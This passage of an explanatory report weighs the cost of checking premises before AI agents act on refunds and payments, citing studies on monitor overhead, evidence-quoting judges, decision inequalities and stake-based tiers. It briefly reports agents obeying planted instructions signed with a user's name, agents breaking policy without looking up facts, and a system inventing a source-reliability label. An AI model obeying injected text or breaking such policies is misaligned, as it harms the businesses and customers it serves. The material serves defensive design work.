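Even true and independent records can't show that a payment should be made. A correctly formed payment requested from a hijacked account matches all of them, and so does a second request to pay an invoice the company settled last week. Zanolini left such requests out of the study and suggests handling them by authenticating the requester, requiring two people to agree, and limiting who may receive money.

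A record of what the company intended to buy would also help, though Zanolini didn't test one. In the three-way match, the purchase order is that record, and it catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered. It won't catch a duplicate invoice unless the system also marks the order as paid, because both copies match the same order and delivery. If the hijacked account has permission to place orders, the attacker can create the purchase order too.

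## What does checking premises cost, and when is it worth it?

A shop could compare every return with the carrier's data, phone every supplier whose bank details change and ask a person about every mismatch. These checks would take computing power and staff time, and they would cause delays, including for honest customers waiting for refunds. For small refunds, the checks could easily cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

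### Time and computation

Detailed measurements of overhead are rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement systems, found that overhead was not quantified for five of the six systems it compared. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts, with timings for a monitor built on Qwen3.8-27B. The monitor read the agent's history, reasoning and proposed action, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in total, and reasoned before it answered. A call took about 33 seconds on one H100, a data-centre processor, and the slowest tenth of calls took more than 55 seconds.

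They also compared the monitor's computation with that of the agent's own turn:

| Agent | Agent's own turn | Monitor's computation as a multiple of the agent's: with caching / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 30 s | 4 / 7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (dense) | not reported | 8 / 16 |
| Gemma-4-26B (mixture of experts) | 8.8 s | 41 / 83 |
| gpt-oss-20b (mixture of experts) | 5.8 s | 64 / 108 |

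The first figure in each pair is the best case because it assumes caching, which means the monitor keeps its work on text it has already read. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only a small part of them. The monitor does roughly the same work in every row, so the multiples differ mainly because some agents need less compute than others. A smaller monitor, or one that answers without reasoning, would also need less compute.

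At an assumed H100 rental price of $3 an hour, a 33-second call costs about three cents. Running 24 calls together cut the processor time to 3.2 seconds each, or about a quarter of a cent, but the whole batch takes more than a minute. That delay matters if a customer is waiting in a chat window, but hardly at all if a payment isn't due for days. *Task-State Governance* (2026) argues that for background jobs in high-stakes business software, an unverified error does far more harm than the delay. This is plausible, though its experiments did not isolate the cost of verification.

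These figures are for a monitor that only reads text, so any outside lookup adds to them. In *TADDLE* (2026), a system that looks for deficient peer reviews, each search of an outside database of papers took about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds. Searching a company's own database would probably be faster, and phoning a supplier takes far longer.

If a program can compare the fields, the shop may not need a model call. According to Rhodes (2026) in *Not Self-Decidable*, a coded check takes microseconds and a model's judgment takes seconds. Rule engines fall in between. *VIGIL* (2026) reports that a solver's decision takes 0.27 seconds and the whole process takes 4.38 seconds, nearly all of it spent on one model call that translates the rules. But VIGIL tests whether an agent followed its instructions, which doesn't establish that the parcel arrived.

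Fetching facts can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a gate that combined a detector with a lookup of the fact that decided whether an action was authorized. With gpt-oss as the agent, violations fell from 13.7% to 4.2%, but task success fell by 4.6 percentage points. Their benchmark pairs every authorized task with an unauthorized one. In ordinary use, forbidden actions are much rarer, so the gate would prevent fewer violations and the lost tasks would matter more by comparison.

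### Errors that a strict evidence rule misses

A monitor can be wrong when it flags an agent for relying on a false premise. One safeguard is to make the monitor quote its evidence. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried this in a system that writes digests and analyses for its operator every day. Unlike a compliance monitor, the observer in this system reads the texts after they are finished, looking for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible prose. The system had once written about a "platform crisis" on the basis of an error page.

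The observer checks each text against five fixed rules. If any rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote the passages that show the problem. A program searches the text for each quotation and discards any that it can't find word for word. If no quotations remain, the observer records the text as clean.

Wu adopted the quotation rule because the observer had wrongly reported an intact text as truncated. It had read only the first 2,000 characters, which ended in the middle of a word. The rule might not have prevented this error, because the last words of the sample do appear in the full text. Wu also made the program tell the judge when the text it is given is only a sample, which addresses the cause more directly.

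The rule lowers recall, the share of real problems that the observer reports. Wu accepts this loss but did not measure it. If a judge finds a real error but misquotes it by one word, its verdict is discarded. Omissions are also hard to report because there is no passage to quote. This would matter for the refund on order 4821, where the evidence against the payment is that the carrier has no record of collecting the parcel. A monitor under this rule could use that evidence only if the lookup returned an explicit "no record found".

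The results so far can't settle how much the rule costs:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on known failures | Caught 6 of 6 |
| Fixed rules on sound texts | No false alarms in 4 |
| Fixed rules on new kinds of failure | Caught 0 of 4 |
| 26 days of trial running, with verdicts recorded but not acted on | No verdicts |
| 12 days of live running | No verdicts |
| 56 further daily runs, up to 5 October 2026 | No verdicts |

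The judge never ran during the 12 live days because none of the fixed rules fired, so the quotation rule had nothing to act on. Wu reported the precision as undefined, as promised in advance. But the observer had missed an error. On 18 August the operator noticed that the system had invented a label for how reliable a source was. Wu also found that 16 of 24 past failures had left no text for such an observer to read.

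### Exposure, privacy and the checker's own mistakes

A monitor that consults more records also reads more text that outsiders can write. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its classifier for this reason. Such text can be persuasive to agents. When an attacker in a study by Fayyazi and colleagues signed planted instructions with the user's name, gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the calls it made for the attacker. A shop can reduce this risk by having a program query the carrier and pass on only "collected: no", without the surrounding free text.

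The same restriction helps with privacy. To confirm a delivery, the monitor needs the return label's number but not the customer's address or order history. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives similar advice about the identity records that patent offices or journals might hold. They should keep as little as possible, only for as long as audits require, and not share it with other institutions.

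The source used to check a premise can also fail. Wu logged ten silent failures of the observer. In one, its tests wrote invented rows into the production history for about two months. A later audit found that a program meant to verify a log returned "ok" after somebody had deleted the entire log. A carrier lookup could fail the same way if a timeout produced an empty answer and the monitor treated it as "no problem found".

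Naito argues that any AI verifier must itself be verified, and that this chain ends with a person whose time is limited. Asking a second model doesn't end the chain. Rhodes tested automatically written checks against a reference model and found that close agreement didn't show a fixed check suited the rule, because the models shared blind spots.

A company can still measure how well its checks work without an endless series of checkers. Wu switches off each fixed rule and confirms that the failure it guards against then goes undetected. A shop could plant refund requests for parcels that it knows never came back and count how many the monitor stops. These tests measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Wu's fixed rules caught all the known failures but none of the new ones.

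### A decision rule

The costs and benefits of a check fit into one inequality. The values here are invented for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the premise is false | 0.5% |
| *r* | Share of false premises that the check catches | 90% |
| *L* | Loss if the action goes ahead on a false premise | The amount of the refund |
| *c* | Cost of running the check | $0.05 |
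| *f* | Chance that the check blocks an action whose premise is true | 1% |
| *B* | Cost of one such false block | $10 |

Without the check, the expected loss is *p*·*L*. With it, the shop pays *c* every time, still loses *L* when the check misses a false premise, and sometimes pays for a false block:

*c* + *p*·(1 − *r*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

The check is worthwhile if this total is less than *p*·*L*, which simplifies to:

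*p*·*r*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

| | $127 refund | $10 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, *p*·*r*·*L* | 0.005 × 0.9 × $127 = $0.57 | 0.005 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.045 |
| Expected cost, *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B* | $0.05 + 0.995 × 0.01 × $10 = $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

With these values, the check saves more than it costs on refunds above about $33. Two thirds of its cost comes from false blocks, so even if the check were free to run, that threshold would fall only to about $22. Accuracy therefore matters more than computing cost. If the check blocked more than about 5% of valid refunds, it would cost more than it saved even on $127 refunds.

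The most important input may be *r*. If the status field is wrong, rereading it has an *r* of 0, so that check isn't worth making, however large the refund. Checking the carrier's data is better only to the extent that the two records don't share the same errors.

The shop may not know *p* before it has audited some returns, but it may not need a precise figure. At $127 the check is worthwhile if more than about one premise in 760 is false. A shop that is confident *p* is well above or below that rate can decide without measuring it.

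The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but fraudsters adapt. If the shop checks only refunds above $33, they will claim $30 several times. Random checks make this riskier for them. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models this kind of oversight, where a validator audits each proposal with a set probability and checks a limited number of randomly chosen claims. Spot checks on $10 refunds lose money by the inequality above, but they discourage fraud and show the shop whether *p* is rising, and the inequality includes neither benefit.

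### When even a check is not enough

The inequality compares only acting immediately with checking first. The shop can also decline to act, for example by handing the case to a person. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its analysis of agents that act on stored facts. An agent may remember a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine printed documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second.

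They prove that as the possible loss rises, the best choice can move from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The last step seems odd, but it follows from using an imperfect check. Suppose that the check is right 90% of the time whether the premise is true or false, that declining costs $10, and that *p* and *c* are as before. By their formulas:

- Below about $240, the agent should act without checking.
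- Between about $240 and $17,800, it should check.
- Above about $17,800, it should decline.

If the check confirms the premise, the chance that it is false is still about 1 in 1,800. On a $20,000 action, that leaves an expected loss of $11, which is more than the $10 cost of declining. The check therefore has no value, because even confirmation wouldn't justify acting. With a perfect check that cost less than $9.95, no potential loss would be too large for checking to be worthwhile.

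Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a gate called AMV-Guard and tested it on 640 simulated cases, each run three times:

| Policy | Average checking cost | Harmful actions the gate allowed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 24% | 63% |
| Fixed policy with the same information | 1.84 | 0% | 39% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 44% |

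AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the fixed policy and still allowed every safe action. Checking everything required more spending and was less safe. The test included premises that no check could settle and checks that gave noisy answers, so the difference probably comes from AMV-Guard's ability to decline. But two thirds of the proposed actions in this test were harmful, so savings could be quite different in a shop where 0.5% of premises are false. A broader measure of harm in the same test was still 7%.

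### Tiers by stakes

A company can turn the inequality into a few tiers of checking. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends something similar. It advises companies to set the threshold for grounding checks according to each agent's risk, add a second model as a judge for high-stakes outputs, and run the checks before an agent stores anything in memory. If a check finds a fabrication, the system flags everything that agent wrote to memory during the session, so that other agents don't build on it.

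The tiers are sensible, but a false "received" in the reference material passes a grounding check at any threshold. Raising the threshold for expensive refunds would then add false blocks without catching any of the wrong records. To protect against those, the higher tier has to bring in a different source:

| Refund | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Under $33 | Status field, plus random spot checks against the carrier's data |
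| $33 to $500 | A program compares the status with the carrier's data |
| Over $500 | The same comparison, and a person inspects the parcel |

The $33 comes from the worked example, and the $500 is arbitrary.

Another way to save money is to check only the actions that look suspicious. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. A small model scores each proposed action, and the agent generates alternatives only if the score is low. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the system compared alternatives at 3.4% of steps and raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. Comparing alternatives at every step cost 2.26 to 3.35 times as much and solved no more tasks. The researchers counted the cost of running the small model as zero, so the real saving is somewhat smaller.

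Checking only what looks suspicious works for poor coding decisions because they often look poor, but a refund based on a false record looks like any other refund. Fayyazi and colleagues ran into this problem with a screen that reads the agent's internal activity in microseconds and flags actions that this activity seems to represent as unauthorized. The screen cut violations sharply when the agent's context already showed that an action was forbidden. It made no real difference on customer-service tasks where gpt-oss often broke the policy without looking up the relevant facts (violations in 14% of episodes without it and 15% with it). Stakes are a better basis for choosing what to check, because the tool call shows the amount of a refund but usually not whether its premise is false.

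Somebody also has to decide which rules a program can check and which need a model or a person. Rhodes found that models are poor at this. Four models sorted the conditions in a deployed credit agent's rules. Of the conditions that needed judgment, they wrongly assigned between 29% and 71% to a fixed check. The sample had only 24 such conditions and the models are old, but all four leaned in the unsafe direction. One rule forbade setting a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a lookup would only confirm the agent's own claim, even though the rule looks simple enough to check that way.

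Rhodes therefore accepts a fixed check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write and passes several tests. Trusting the four models whenever they all agreed wrongly left seven conditions to a program, and these requirements reduced that number to three. They also reduced the share of model calls that the checks replaced from 56% to 27%. A company that writes its own policy can avoid much of the problem by having people sort the rules once, before the agent starts work.

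### Limits instead of judgments

Naito is more sceptical of checking content. The argument concerns patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI lets people submit far more than reviewers can read. Review works only if the total time needed to review submissions stays within the hours that reviewers have. If the time needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the breakdown by only 2.6 years. Naito thinks a filter that judges content doesn't solve this, because somebody must catch an AI filter's mistakes, and a human filter uses up the hours it is meant to save.

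Naito would instead limit how much reaches the reviewers. A program scores each submission on features it can count, such as pages and claims, and the institution caps its weekly review hours. Anyone who wants to submit more or longer documents than the rules allow has to spend time to do so, for example by waiting at an office that verifies their identity. In Naito's simulations, this gained a median of three years over hiring and training alone. The advantage mostly disappeared if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, and Naito concedes that they might need only one or two. The limits on submissions per person held up better.

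A defender of premise checks can reply that Naito's argument excludes fields where a mechanical test can establish correctness. Comparing a bank account number with a supplier register is close to such a test, and fluent text doesn't change the result. Naito's argument applies more strongly to a model that judges a contract clause or a customer's account of a broken vase.

Naito's side can answer that people still have to review the mismatches. In the earlier example, requiring two records to agree held up about 2% of valid refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, that is 20 cases, or more than three hours' work at ten minutes each. At 10,000 refunds a day, it is 33 hours, enough to keep four people busy full time. When Fayyazi and colleagues let a model approver pass unclear requests to a person, it did so for a quarter of them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that people who receive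 too many requests stop reading them carefully.

Naito's limits apply to what reviewers receive, but a company can also limit what an agent may do. Such a limit can guarantee a maximum loss, which no check of content can do. If the shop allows 20 unchecked refunds a day of at most $33 each, it can lose no more than $660 a day on them, however many of its records are false.

A daily limit on small refunds treats honest and dishonest claims alike. If a fraudster uses up the allowance by filing 20 claims in the morning and the shop refuses everything after that, it turns down honest customers too. The shop can avoid this by checking claims over the limit instead of refusing them. It then runs a carrier lookup on the twenty-first small claim of the day, at an expected cost of $0.15, although the claim's size alone would not justify the lookup.
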